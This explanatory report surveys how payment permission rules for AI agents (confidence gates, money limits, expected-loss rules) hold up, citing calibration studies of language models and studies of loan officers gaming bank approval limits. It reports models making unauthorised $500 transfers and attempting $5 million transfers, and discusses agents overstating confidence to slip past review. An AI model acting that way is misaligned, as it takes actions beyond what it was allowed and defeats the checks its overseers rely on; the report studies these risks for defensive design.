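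The largest difference between loan officers and AI agents is probably speed. Before the registry change, a loan officer at the Argentine bank handled 43 borrowers on average, while a payment agent might handle 1,000 invoices in a day. At a bank, a limit on each borrower also largely limits the total an officer can lend, because the officer can only process so many applications.

The EBA's draft guidelines would also have had banks limit the number of approvals. The reply quoted earlier objected that the number of decisions an officer makes isn't correlated with the risk the bank takes. Another response said that such limits would delay customers and wouldn't reflect the quality of the staff. The final text mentions limits on time and size instead. The objections are reasonable for human officers, who make different mistakes from one another. They are weaker for an AI agent, because every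 copy of a model can accept the same forged invoice on the same afternoon.

Because an agent works quickly, the company can test it on thousands of old invoices before letting it pay any new ones, and compare its answers with what turned out to be correct. A bank can't do that with a new loan officer, and may have to wait years to find out which of the officer's loans go bad.

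## Whether an agent's stated confidence is accurate and responds to stakes

Because AI agents work quickly, researchers can collect thousands of their stated confidence figures and compare them with the outcomes. Most of these tests use exam questions, web research or simulated tasks instead of real payments, so the exact percentages won't apply to invoices, though the patterns may.

The tests check whether the agent's stated confidence is accurate, whether it is higher for good results than for bad ones, and whether the agent acts on it. An agent fails the last of these if it pays a $5,000 invoice as readily as a $50 one when it is 95% sure of both. This failure matters mainly when the company leaves the decision to the agent, for example by writing the cost of errors into its instructions.

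### Stated confidence and actual success

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, had five models research difficult questions, mostly on the web, and report their confidence at every step. The models, which anyone can download, were Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen3.5-122B, GLM-4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6. Halfway through a task, average confidence was 77%, but only 31% of attempts succeeded. By the end, average confidence had dropped to 65%, still 34 points above the success rate.

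An error of that size would make the expected-loss rule unreliable even for small sums. At 77% confidence, a $20 invoice has an expected loss of $4.60, so a $5 review looks slightly too expensive. If the agent is actually right only 31% of the time, the expected loss is $13.80, well above the price of the review.

Models are also overconfident before they start a task. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to estimate their chance of completing command-line tasks from the description alone. On two sets of tasks, the frontier model GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 and 15 percentage points. Tmax-9B, a much smaller model, overestimated its rate by 22 and 24 points, and Qwen3.5-9B by 38 and 41. Every model lowered its estimates on the second, harder set, but by less than its success rate fell.

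A model's stated confidence can be accurate on one kind of question and far off on another. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set written by experts. The model's average stated confidence was similar on both, at 94% and 89%, but its confidence was off by an average of about 6 points on GPQA Diamond and 51 points on Humanity's Last Exam. A company that finds its agent well calibrated on routine invoices therefore shouldn't assume the same for unusual ones, where the company most needs a warning.

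Tools can increase or reduce a model's overconfidence. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared the confidence of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, with and without tools on questions it got wrong in every setup. On a set of factual questions, its average confidence in these wrong answers was 88% without tools, 90% with web search and 95% after training to use search. On a set of competition maths problems, it was 97% without tools, 92% with software that runs code and 87% after training to use that software.

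Xuan and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the feedback each tool gives. A search nearly always returns something, and the model may become confident just because it has searched, whereas faulty code often produces an error message. This is plausible, but they tested search on factual questions and code on maths, so the subject could explain part of the difference. If they are right, an invoice agent should gain more from recalculating the total, which can reveal a mistake, than from looking up the supplier online, since a fraudster can set up a convincing website in an afternoon.

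### Ranking good results above bad ones

For a confidence gate, ranking likely successes above likely failures matters more than giving accurate figures. In web research tests by Li and colleagues, stated confidence had an area under the ROC curve of only about 0.60 halfway through a task (0.5 is chance). The area was still below 0.70 when 90% of the steps were done, but reached 0.85 at the end. Stated confidence also did better than four measures based on the probabilities the model assigned to its own words.

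The researchers attribute the late jump to agents changing direction. An agent often abandons one line of research for another, so its early confidence may refer to an idea it later drops. On BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online, 87% of attempts included at least one detectable change of direction, with an average of 8.5 per attempt. After the last change, confidence predicted much better whether the answer was right.

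Confidence was more useful midway through command-line tasks. Three models scored 0.66 to 0.78 halfway through and 0.79 to 0.87 at the end. Commands can change files, which makes starting again harder, and the agents changed direction less often. An invoice agent mostly reads and compares documents before it pays, so it is closer to a research agent in this respect. The best time to ask for its confidence is probably just before it sends the money.

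Treating confidence below 90% at the end of the research tasks as a warning caught 76% of the failures, and 88% of the warnings were correct. The 88% is high partly because about 62% of the attempts failed. For payments, most warnings would be false alarms. Suppose an invoice agent gets 20 of 1,000 invoices wrong and its confidence separates good from bad equally well. A clerk would review about 15 of the 20 bad invoices and roughly 165 good ones. At $5 per review, that would cost about $900.

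That could still be worth the cost. If a wrong payment costs $300 on average, the clerk prevents $4,500 of losses. But the agent pays the other five bad invoices with a stated confidence of 90% or more, and the gate doesn't limit the size of those payments.

### Training models to report better figures

Training can make a model's stated confidence more accurate. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) tests this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, and briefly with a 14B version. At each step of a task, the model estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. A lower Brier score for that estimate brought a higher reward, so the average reward was highest when the estimate matched the true chance of success. In a simulated household where the agent moves around and handles objects through text commands, training reduced the average calibration error from 0.42 to between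 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward.

Much of that improvement came from learning how often the agent fails. Its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, closer to the 5.7% of steps that belonged to successful attempts. An agent that stated 5.7% at every step would have had almost no calibration error, but its confidence could not have been used to distinguish steps in successful attempts from steps in failed ones.

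The ranking also improved, though less, rising from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79 over the first three steps. Among the 10% of early steps where the agent was most confident, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. Hathidara found that the model had become better at recognising which tasks it would fail. It had not become detectably better at telling good attempts at the same task from bad ones, although a second simulated environment showed some early improvement in this.

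For an invoice agent, this would mean recognising that a forty-line builder's invoice is difficult but not noticing that it had misread line 17. The clerk would still benefit from getting the difficult invoices, but a careless error on an easy invoice would probably go through.

A poorly designed reward can also make the model worse at its task. Xuan and colleagues tried a reward that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts the squared difference between that score and the stated confidence. Under this reward, a model that states its true probability p of being right receives p² on average. With a 30% chance of being right, it receives 0.09, barely more than the 0 it would get for any wrong answer stated with zero confidence. The reward therefore does little to encourage the model to try hard questions.

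On factual questions not used in training, this reward cut the calibration error of Qwen2.5-7B from 0.44 to 0.05, but accuracy fell from 41% to 24%. An invoice agent trained this way might match invoices carelessly and then truthfully report that it is unsure about most of the matches. A revised reward gave every correct answer at least 1 and every wrong answer at most 0. It kept accuracy at 41% while reducing the calibration error to 0.15 and raising the ranking score from 0.78 to 0.84.

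These results show that training can improve both the figure and the ranking in small models, but not that it would produce the 99% or 99.9% confidence needed for large payments.

### Changing the penalty for a wrong answer

Wang and colleagues also tested whether models become more cautious when errors cost more. Their test, RiskEval, gives one point for a correct answer and none for abstaining, and subtracts a penalty for a wrong answer. The instructions state the penalty, which ranges from 0.1 to 100 points. As in the scoring that Kalai and colleagues propose, a higher penalty means that the model should be surer before it answers. With a penalty of λ, its probability of being right should be at least

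λ / (1 + λ)

The same formula applies to invoices. Compared with sending an invoice to the clerk, paying it correctly saves the review cost, and paying it wrongly loses the stake minus the review cost. The penalty is that loss divided by the saving. The table converts each penalty into an invoice amount, assuming a review costs $5 and catches every error.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer | Invoice that needs the same confidence |
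|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | $5.50 |
| 1 | 50% | $10 |
| 10 | 91% | $55 |
| 100 | 99% | $505 |

The researchers tested ten models: GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemma 3n, Qwen3-Next-Thinking, and DeepSeek-V3.2 with and without extended reasoning. The models' stated confidence hardly changed with the penalty for a wrong answer, which is correct because a higher penalty doesn't make an answer more or less likely to be right. But the models also kept answering nearly every question, when they should have declined more often as the penalty rose.

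The researchers then applied the formula outside the model. Software compared each model's stated confidence with the required level and withheld the answer if the confidence was too low. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, this raised GPT-5-nano's average score from −0.688 to −0.004 and Gemini 3 Flash's from −0.517 to −0.169. (The scores are divided by 1 + λ, so that large penalties don't dominate the average.)

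All ten models improved but still scored below zero, the score for never answering. GPT-5-nano came close to zero, probably because its stated confidence averaged 51% and the rule required at least 91%, so the software withheld most of its answers. Gemini 3 Flash was right more often, but its stated confidence averaged 89%, so more of its wrong answers got through. Outside software can apply the rule correctly, but it can't correct stated confidence that is too high.

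The wording of the instructions may partly explain why the model did not abstain more often. Both versions told the model to provide its best answer. The second also told it to use its confidence and abstain if it was not confident enough, but its behaviour barely changed.

### The effect of wording

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) separated the effect of the wording from the effect of the stakes. The main tests used 12 versions of four open models (OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3) with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The instructions told each model to answer only if its probability of being correct was above a stated threshold. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by less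 than one percentage point, when it should have raised it.

The agent refused 91% of cases, but it would have refused about as many at any of the thresholds Moon tested with that line, so the high refusal rate is not evidence that it was following the threshold carefully. To find out whether an agent responds to the stakes, a company has to change the amount at stake, keep the rest of the case the same, and see whether the decision changes.

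Larger models may do better. Moon cites a case study by Kalai and colleagues in which four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, which contradicts the flat results in RiskEval. But they still didn't abstain enough, and at thresholds of 75% and 90% all four scored worse than a model that always abstains.

Moon also tested a threshold applied by software outside the model. The software compared the threshold with the probability the model assigned to its answer being correct, adjusted to match past results. As the threshold rose from 50% to 75% and then 90%, the share of questions answered fell from 46% to 17% and then 4%.

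However, the adjustment needs suitable data. When Moon fitted the adjustment on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, the results at a 75% threshold were worse than never answering. For one model, an adjustment based on 100 questions with known answers did not beat never answering at that threshold, but one based on 200 did slightly. Thresholds near 99% would need many more questions, for the same reasons that high confidence is hard to confirm on invoices.

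### Escalating loan decisions

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested escalation more directly, on tasks that included loan approval. A model read an application to LendingClub, an online lender, with details such as the applicant's credit score, debts and requested amount. It predicted whether the lender had approved the loan. It then saw its own prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate to a person. A prediction counted as correct if it matched the lender's decision, so the test doesn't measure whether the borrower repaid.

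The researchers usually gave the model a hint about how reliable its prediction would be, for example that the lender approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. This let them see how accurate a model had to be before it stopped escalating. They defined its implied threshold as the accuracy at which it escalated half the time, and estimated it from loan approval and three other tasks.

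The eight models' thresholds ranged from 53% to above 100%. GPT-5-mini's was 53% and GPT-5-nano's was 91%. Qwen3.5-9B's was 56%, and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B's was 81%. Mistral Small's was 85% and Llama 4 Maverick's was 92%. The thresholds for Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3.3 70B were above 100%, which means the fitted line had those two models escalating more than half the time even with perfect accuracy.

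If a review costs $5, a 53% threshold is right for a stake of about $11, and a 92% threshold is right for a stake of about $63. None of these thresholds was a mistake, because the models had received no information about costs. But a company that replaced one model with another could change how many invoices reach the clerk without changing its own rules.

The researchers also removed the hint and inferred each model's implicit estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. If a model escalated as often without the hint as it did when told it was 90% accurate, they took its estimate to be 90%. The estimate was too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). It is inferred from behaviour, so it is only indirect evidence about stated confidence.

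A company that checks only the average can miss large errors here too. GPT-5-mini's estimate averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%. But it was 38 points too low on one group of loan applications and 27 points too high on one group of online comments.

In another experiment, the researchers told the model that acting on a wrong prediction costs four times as much as escalating, which makes 75% confidence the correct threshold for acting. They also tested it with more room to reason. The table shows how often two models chose correctly between acting and escalating.

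| Setup | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Costs not stated, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

This result is more encouraging than RiskEval's, and the design probably explains much of the difference. Here the models received the accuracy figure instead of having to estimate it, and they decided whether to escalate in a separate step after making the prediction. Reasoning alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because the two reasoning models in RiskEval also kept answering. A company that wants its agent to weigh costs should therefore ask it about escalation separately, state the costs, and give it a measured error rate.

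The researchers next trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that calculated the expected cost of an error. When the prompt included the accuracy, the trained model made the right choice almost 100% of the time, including on a task it had not seen in training. Without the accuracy, it was right about 84% of the time. It still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%.

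Even the 84% overstates how well the model did. In some of the tests, an error cost 50 times as much as an escalation, which makes the correct threshold 98%, so any made-up confidence level between 75% and 85% leads to the right decision, which is to escalate. When an error cost four times as much, the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time. Training had taught it to do a calculation that payment software can already do, but not to estimate the probability that the calculation requires.

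### Training a model to follow the stakes

Developers could also train the model to make the decision itself, by penalising wrong answers. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that a fixed penalty teaches the model a fixed threshold, so if the cost of errors changes, developers generally have to retrain the model or choose another. This is a serious problem for invoices, because the required confidence depends on the amount. The paper proposes training a model to follow whatever confidence target the user states, and reports that this allows fine control without outside software.

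Moon's results with a simpler method show that such training can be fragile. A version of OLMo 3 trained at thresholds of 50% and 90% answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at 30%, although it should answer more questions at a lower threshold. Training at four thresholds largely corrected this. But adding an instruction to reply in only a few words raised the share of questions the model answered at the 75% threshold from 5% to 93%.

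A company could easily add a harmless request for short replies to its agent's instructions, and it would be alarming if that also removed the agent's caution about payments. This result is from one small model, and a better method might avoid the problem, but a threshold in the payment software wouldn't have it.

### High-stakes actions

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on using tools that change something, rather than on answering exam questions. The models worked as agents in simulated workplaces, with tools for jobs such as sending email and transferring money. They included six OpenAI models from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5, three Claude models up to Opus 4.7, two Gemini models and six open-weight models. The test has 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks. In one task of each pair the agent should act, and in the other a small change means that it should refuse or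 ask for clarification. A model passes a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

One of the eight categories covers high-stakes actions, whose consequences would be out of proportion to the task. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 53.3% of these pairs, and the worst, DeepSeek V4 Pro, passed 6.7%. The 17 models averaged about 36%, compared with 46% across all categories. Each category has only 30 to 39 pairs, so small differences between models are unreliable.

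A model can fail a pair by refusing when it should act, as well as by acting recklessly. Claude Opus 4.7 passed only 48.1% of the high-stakes pairs. But where it completed the task that called for action, it also held back on the matching task 77.5% of the time, compared with 60.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A company that mainly wants to avoid bad payments might therefore prefer Opus 4.7, despite its lower score.

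The models were also no more careful when their actions would change something. On tasks where the agent should hold back, they did so correctly 58.5% of the time when the task involved a change, such as deleting a file, and 61.8% of the time when it involved only retrieving information. In the categories where the problem appeared during the work, the agent had seen the warning and went ahead anyway in 74% of the failures. A confidence gate might not have prevented those failures, because a model that ignores a warning may also state high confidence.

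Some of the errors involved payments. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 made unauthorised $500 transfers after acknowledging that a required verification tool was missing. GPT-5.1, GPT-OSS 120B and DeepSeek V4 Pro tried to transfer $5 million. Those transfers failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money, so its balance acted as a spending limit.

Newer models than these are now available and may be more careful, but they still need testing, because Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had opposite results in Chen and colleagues' double-payment test. Liu and colleagues also found that better task performance did not reliably bring better judgement about when to stop. From one generation to the next, the Claude and Gemini models improved at holding back, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at completing tasks but worse at holding back.

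### The most useful part of the signal

Of the three properties, ranking has the best evidence. Models usually state lower confidence after tasks they failed than after tasks they completed correctly, so a company can use stated confidence to decide which payments the clerk should see. But the stated confidence is often far too high, and a correction that works for one kind of case can fail on another.

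The claim that models become more cautious on their own when errors cost more has the weakest evidence. A lack of such caution is also the easiest weakness to work around, because payment software can use the invoice amount and a measured error rate to decide whether to hold a payment. The agent then only has to rank invoices by how confident it is, and a money limit holds the large ones, including those it is confidently wrong about.

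## How loan officers behave when their authority runs out

Banks have used approval limits for decades, so economists can study in their records how loan officers respond. When someone else has to approve a borrower's rating, officers tend to propose a better one. When a computer score decides whether a loan can go ahead, some officers change the borrower's details until the score is good enough. This matters for AI agents because a permission rule that uses stated confidence also relies on a figure supplied by the agent it governs.

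### Ratings that need a second approval

*Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms* (Brown, Schaller and colleagues, 2015) studied 10,568 ratings of 3,661 small businesses by 580 loan officers at six Swiss banks between 2006 and 2013. All six banks used the same rating system, which ran from 1 (most likely to default) to 8 (least likely). A loan officer's rank and the bank's exposure to the client determined whether the officer could set the rating alone. In 77% of cases, a credit officer had to approve it. Loan officers' pay depended at least indirectly on how much they lent, while credit officers' pay did not.

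The system first calculates a financial score from the client's accounts, age and repayment record. The loan officer then answers seven questions about the quality of the client's management and the outlook for the business, rating each as below average, average or above average. The system combines the answers with the financial score to produce a rating. The officer can override that rating, but has to file a report giving the reasons. An officer who wants a better rating for a client can therefore either answer the questions generously or override the result.

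The researchers compared each proposed rating with the one the client would have received if the officer had answered "average" to every question and made no override. Officers with full authority raised ratings by an average of 0.06 of a notch. When a credit officer had to approve the rating, the average increase was 0.28. After adjusting for differences among clients and officers, the researchers estimated that required approval raised ratings by about 0.20 of a notch, equivalent to rating one client in five a full notch higher.

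This is surprising at first, because an officer with full authority can also help a client with a generous rating, and nobody will correct it. Brown and colleagues explain the result with a theory by the economist Navin Kartik about people who share information but want different things. The person reporting exaggerates, and the person deciding expects this and discounts the report. That discount would unfairly lower an honest officer's rating of a client, so honest officers have a reason to exaggerate too. In the theory, people exaggerate less when lying is worse for them, for example because they are more likely to get caught.

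On average, the credit officers lowered the proposed ratings by 0.12 of a notch. They reversed about one in six overrides, but there was no clear sign that they corrected generous answers to the seven questions. This is probably because an override comes with a report that draws attention to it, while an answer of "above average" for management looks like an ordinary opinion.

Experienced loan officers used the method that credit officers rarely corrected. The table shows how many notches loan officers raised ratings because of the approval requirement.

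| Method | Less experienced officers | More experienced officers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to the seven questions | 0.045 | 0.129 |
| Overrides | 0.160 | 0.072 |
| Total | 0.205 | 0.201 |

Total inflation hardly changed with experience, but most of it moved from overrides to the answers. Only 126 of the 580 officers had done enough ratings to appear in the experienced group, so some of the difference may come from who stayed in the job. After a credit officer corrected a loan officer's rating, the loan officer inflated the next one about as much as usual.

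Stated confidence is more like the seven answers than like an override. A clerk can check an invoice against the purchase order, but has no document for checking a confidence figure of 0.97.

### Whether the approval rule caused the inflation

The main weakness of the Swiss study is that the approval rules differed mostly between banks. Three of the six banks required approval for at least 90% of ratings, and two required it for almost none. If the banks that required approval also had more aggressive sales targets, their officers might have inflated ratings for that reason.

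To address this, Brown and colleagues first looked only at three banks that applied one rule to nearly all their officers, and found a difference of 0.24 of a notch. This makes it unlikely that the result comes from banks giving less authority to their weaker officers, but the comparison is still between different banks.

They then looked at the one bank that had many ratings of each kind (2,192 that needed approval and 757 that didn't), which makes it the fairest comparison in the study. The difference there was only 0.09 of a notch, the weakest result in the study and too uncertain to distinguish from zero. It rose to 0.16 and became statistically significant when they stopped adjusting for the officers' experience and gender. Officers with more authority at this bank also tended to have more experience, so it is hard to say which mattered.

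Other checks support the researchers' explanation. Clients in the two groups had almost identical financial scores, although those who needed approval were larger. The inflation was also about as large in later years as in the first year after each bank introduced the rating system, so it wasn't just a reaction to new software.

The researchers excluded six other banks where an override automatically sent the rating to a credit officer, because they couldn't have told whether the review led to the override or the override led to the review. But those banks had the rule that most resembles a confidence gate, since the loan officer's own input decided whether anyone checked it. At the six banks in the study, a loan officer could propose a better rating to try to influence the review's result, but not to avoid the review.

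Some evidence points the other way. Brown and colleagues cite a 2014 working paper by Thomas Mosk, *Strategic Use of Information and the Allocation of Authority*, which found that loan officers manipulated information less after losing the power to decide. They point out that the line managers who took over the decisions had goals similar to the officers' own. An officer has less need to exaggerate to someone who also wants the loan to go through. That could explain why manipulation didn't increase, but not why it fell.

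### Repeated entries at a cut-off

A bank might try to prevent this by removing opinions from the rating and using only facts it can check. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) studies a large European bank that did this for consumer loans. The data cover 242,011 applications handled by 5,634 loan officers from May 2008 to June 2010.

The officer entered details such as the customer's income, debts and living costs, and the system returned a rating from 1 (best) to 24 (worst). If the rating was worse than the cut-off, the system rejected the application, and the officer couldn't overrule it. But the officer could change the details and ask for a new rating. The bank's official records kept only the last attempt, but one risk-management system kept them all, and most officers didn't know about it.

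Officers could earn a bonus of up to 25% of their salary, based on the loans they made and not on whether customers repaid. On average, the fee for completing a loan was about 20 times the extra fee for a rating one notch better. An officer therefore had a strong reason to get a loan past the cut-off and little reason to improve its rating further.

One example from May 2009, when the cut-off was 11, took 13 minutes from start to finish. A customer applied for €4,000, and the officer entered existing debts of €23,000. The rating was 12, so the system rejected the application. The officer raised the customer's monthly income from €1,900 to €1,950, which made no difference, and then cut the debts to €10,000, which brought the rating to 11. The officer next tried debts of €19,000, which failed, then went back to €10,000 and completed the loan.

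The bank had tightened the cut-off from 14 to 11 in January 2009 because of the financial crisis, but had not lowered its officers' sales targets. The table shows the average number of times officers entered an application, grouped by its first rating.

| First rating | Entries when the cut-off was 14 | Entries when the cut-off was 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1.81 | 1.93 |
| 12 | 1.93 | 2.76 |
| 14 | 2.09 | 2.58 |
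| 15 | 3.23 | 2.73 |

The number of entries jumped between ratings 14 and 15 under the old cut-off, and between 11 and 12 under the new one. The customers who first got a 12 probably didn't become much harder to describe in January 2009, so the change in the cut-off is the best explanation. This is stronger causal evidence than the Swiss study's, because the same bank changed its rule while the pay system stayed the same. About 16% of the applications that failed on the first entry had passed by the last one.

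Among loans that only just passed the old cut-off, 12.15% of those with more than two entries defaulted within a year, compared with 7.09% of the others. Under the new cut-off, the figures were 10.11% and 7.83%. At ratings further from the cut-off, there was no significant difference. Some of the extra entries could have been honest corrections of typing errors, but loans corrected for that reason should have been no riskier than others with the same final rating.

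The changes officers made also suggest manipulation. Loans were more likely to default if the officer had reduced the customer's recorded debts or costs, or had spent less time on each entry. Officers needed a document to add income, but could leave out a debt without any paperwork. The bank checked the documents for a random sample of loans after lending the money, so officers ran some risk of getting caught.

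Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020) report in *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, the published version of the study, that manipulation was widespread among officers. Officers with lower sales manipulated more towards the end of the year. They estimate that the incentives cut the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points, and conclude that banks must either avoid skewed incentives or have reliable ways to detect false entries.

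### What the score cut-off means for each rule

The European bank's cut-off applied to a score, not an amount of money. It also led to rejection instead of a second opinion, which gave officers more reason to get around it than an ordinary approval limit would. The results therefore apply differently to each kind of permission rule.

These findings are most worrying for a gate based on the agent's stated confidence. The bank's software enforced the cut-off without exception, but officers still got past it because they supplied the information behind the score. Payment software that enforces a minimum confidence has the same weakness if the agent can change its stated confidence and resubmit the payment. A company can reduce the risk by recording every confidence figure the agent reports for an invoice and applying the gate to the first one.

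The study didn't test a money limit, so it provides much less evidence about one. An officer who deletes a debt gets a better score and still makes the same €4,000 loan. A money limit is harder to manipulate because getting under it means lending less or splitting the loan, which changes what the customer receives.

The expected-loss rule has the same weakness, and overstated confidence costs more on larger invoices. If a review costs $5, an agent that is 98% sure of a $5,000 invoice could avoid the review by stating 99.91%, an overstatement of less than two percentage points. The company would then accept an expected loss of $100 that the rule had calculated as $4.50.

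The bank's officers put more effort into larger loans, which brought them larger fees. The researchers estimated that an application for about €20,700 had 12% more entries than a similar one for €10,000.

Manipulation would also be harder to notice under the expected-loss rule. With a confidence gate at 0.95, an unusual number of payments at 0.95 or 0.96 would be a warning sign. Under the expected-loss rule, the required confidence varies with the amount, so the stated confidences wouldn't cluster around a single value. The company would have to calculate each payment's expected loss and look for a cluster just below $5.

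### Whether loans cluster just below the limit

If loan officers want to avoid a second approval, loan sizes should cluster just below the officers' approval limits. No published study seems to measure this directly. This is a significant gap because the main advantage of a money limit is that the amount is hard to manipulate.

Officers have a reason to stay under the limit. Skrastins and Vig report that at the Indian bank with three levels of branch, an application took about 10 days if the branch could approve it. If it had to go to a higher office, it took about two months, because the bank sent the files by post. A customer who wanted slightly more than the limit might well have preferred a smaller loan seven weeks sooner.

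When that bank raised a branch's limit, the branch made more of the larger loans it could now approve itself. The chance that it made at least one in a given quarter rose by 3.3 percentage points, or about a fifth. Before the change, officers may have been shrinking these loans to fit the limit, or customers may have gone elsewhere to avoid the delay. Alternatively, managers may have assessed the loans better when they could meet the borrower. Skrastins and Vig favour an explanation based on better information.

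A company can run its own test with payment records. For example, before it introduces a $500 limit, it might pay 60 invoices a month between $450 and $500 and 55 between $500 and $550. If the numbers afterwards are 85 and 30, about 25 invoices a month have probably moved below the limit. The company needs the earlier months for comparison because many suppliers charge $499 for reasons unrelated to the limit. It should also look for several payments to one supplier within a few days, since an agent that can't change the price could still pay in parts.

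### Authority and effort

Limits may also affect how hard officers work to understand a borrower. Economists distinguish hard information, such as a company's sales figures, from soft information, such as an impression that the owner is reliable. Soft information takes effort to gather and is difficult to put in a report, so an officer who expects someone else to make the decision may not bother to gather it.

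Liberti tested this in *Initiative, Incentives, and Soft Information* (2018), using a reorganisation at a financial institution that gave some loan officers more authority than others. Those who gained the most put more effort into producing soft information, and relied on it more, than those who gained less or none.

Skrastins and Vig studied the opposite change. After the Indian bank upgraded a branch, junior managers could still approve the same small loans, but the new senior manager could overrule them. The researchers studied only loans below 500,000 rupees (about $11,000) because every branch could approve them before and after the change. They compared the roughly 500 branches that changed level during the study with branches that didn't.

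Adding a layer of management reduced a branch's new lending in this range by 9.9% and the number of borrowers by 4.5%. The share of lending that was at least 60 days late within a year rose by 1.4 percentage points, against an average of 4.2%. Loan sizes also became more alike, which suggests that managers were distinguishing less between borrowers. The added layer changed the chance that someone would overrule the decision, but it didn't change the limit on the loans.

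The effects were smaller for returning customers, whom the bank already knew, and in states where more people reported paying bribes for banking services. The estimates suggest that the effects disappeared or reversed in the most corrupt state. A senior manager who can overrule decisions may discourage effort, but may also stop a junior manager from selling loans for bribes. The larger loans that branches could now approve did better, but not by enough to make up for the losses on small ones. The bank's overall profits rose during the period, but the researchers don't credit the reorganisation because they had no similar bank for comparison.

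*Authority, Information, and Credit Terms* (Bellucci, Borisov and Zazzaro, 2023) comes closer to testing a money limit by itself. It examines an Italian regional bank that doubled the local approval limit at five branches from €150,000 to €300,000 in 2005, which moved 48 existing credit lines from headquarters to local loan officers. The share of these that required collateral rose from 40% to 50%, while among 220 credit lines of similar size at other branches it rose from 34% to 58%. Collateral use therefore rose by about 14 percentage points less where officers gained authority. Interest rates showed no clear difference.

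The officers may have asked for less collateral because they knew their clients better than headquarters did, or because they were more lenient with them. Bellucci and colleagues prefer the first explanation, because the effect was stronger for long-standing clients and those near the branch. But an officer might also find it harder to demand collateral from a neighbour, and 48 credit lines is a small number to base a conclusion on.

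The Swiss results fit the theory about effort less well. If officers had made less effort when a credit officer would decide, they should have answered "average" more often and made fewer overrides, but Brown and colleagues found no sign of this. This may be because the officers' pay depended on lending, which still gave them a reason to influence the rating.

Loan officers' accountability may matter as much as their authority. *The Impact of Incentives and Communication Costs on Information Production and Use* (Qian, Strahan and Yang, 2015) studies a large state-owned Chinese bank that reformed its lending in 2002 and 2003. Before the reform, a group of loan officers produced each borrower's rating together. Afterwards, a single officer had to sign each rating, and the bank could hold that officer liable if an inaccurate rating led to bad loans. The ratings became better at predicting which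 borrowers would default, and the bank gave them more weight when it set interest rates.

A committee still had the final say on each loan after the reform, so a second approval doesn't always lead to worse information, at least when the person providing the information has to answer for it. But the reform increased the officers' responsibility and liability together, so the study can't show which improved the ratings.

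It isn't clear that any of this applies to an AI agent. An agent may read an invoice just as carefully whether or not a clerk will check it. If so, the company has less to lose from a low limit than a bank does. Since an agent can't be punished, a company has to find another way to discourage inaccurate figures.

### Pay for volume

Most of these officers had a reason to lend more, which makes it hard to separate the effect of limits from the effect of pay. In *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information*, Agarwal and Ben-David (2014) studied a case in which only the pay changed. In January 2005, a large US bank cut fixed salaries by 20% for about half of its small-business loan officers in New England and offered them a bonus based on the number and value of their loans and how quickly they made decisions. The other officers stayed on a fixed salary.

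The bank chose the officers according to which of two old personnel systems held their records, and the two groups had made similar loans the year before. The approval process stayed the same. In each branch, a credit committee made up of the branch manager and the loan officers decided on loans.

The bank wanted officers to find new customers, but the number and quality of applications hardly changed. Officers on the new plan approved more of the applications. They made 31% more loans, and the average loan was 15% larger. They approved more than the customer had asked for in 17.4% of approvals, compared with about 3.5% in the other group. The default rate rose by 24%.

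On average, neither the officers' own risk ratings nor the borrowers' credit scores got worse. But the credit scores now had almost twice as much influence on approval, while the officers' risk ratings had little or none. Agarwal and Ben-David conclude that the officers were ignoring unfavourable soft information. The bonus plan excluded officers if more than 5% of their approvals were unsatisfactory, but this check didn't prevent the rise in defaults, and the bank cancelled the plan early in 2006.

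The experiment shows that pay can change lending decisions a great deal when limits stay the same. The officers helped decide how much each customer borrowed and raised the amount when it increased their bonus, so an amount of money isn't always a neutral input. If they had also faced a strict limit, they would have had a reason to raise loans to just below it. An agent that pays a supplier's invoice has less control over the amount, but one that negotiates a price or sets a refund amount is closer to the officers' position.

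Pay doesn't explain everything. At the European bank, officers' extra entries moved to the new cut-off even though the bonus system hadn't changed, so the rule determined which loans they manipulated. Managers at the Indian bank had little performance pay and remained responsible for their bad loans for up to three years after leaving a branch, yet their lending got worse when the bank put someone above them.

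## Whether agents overstate confidence to avoid review

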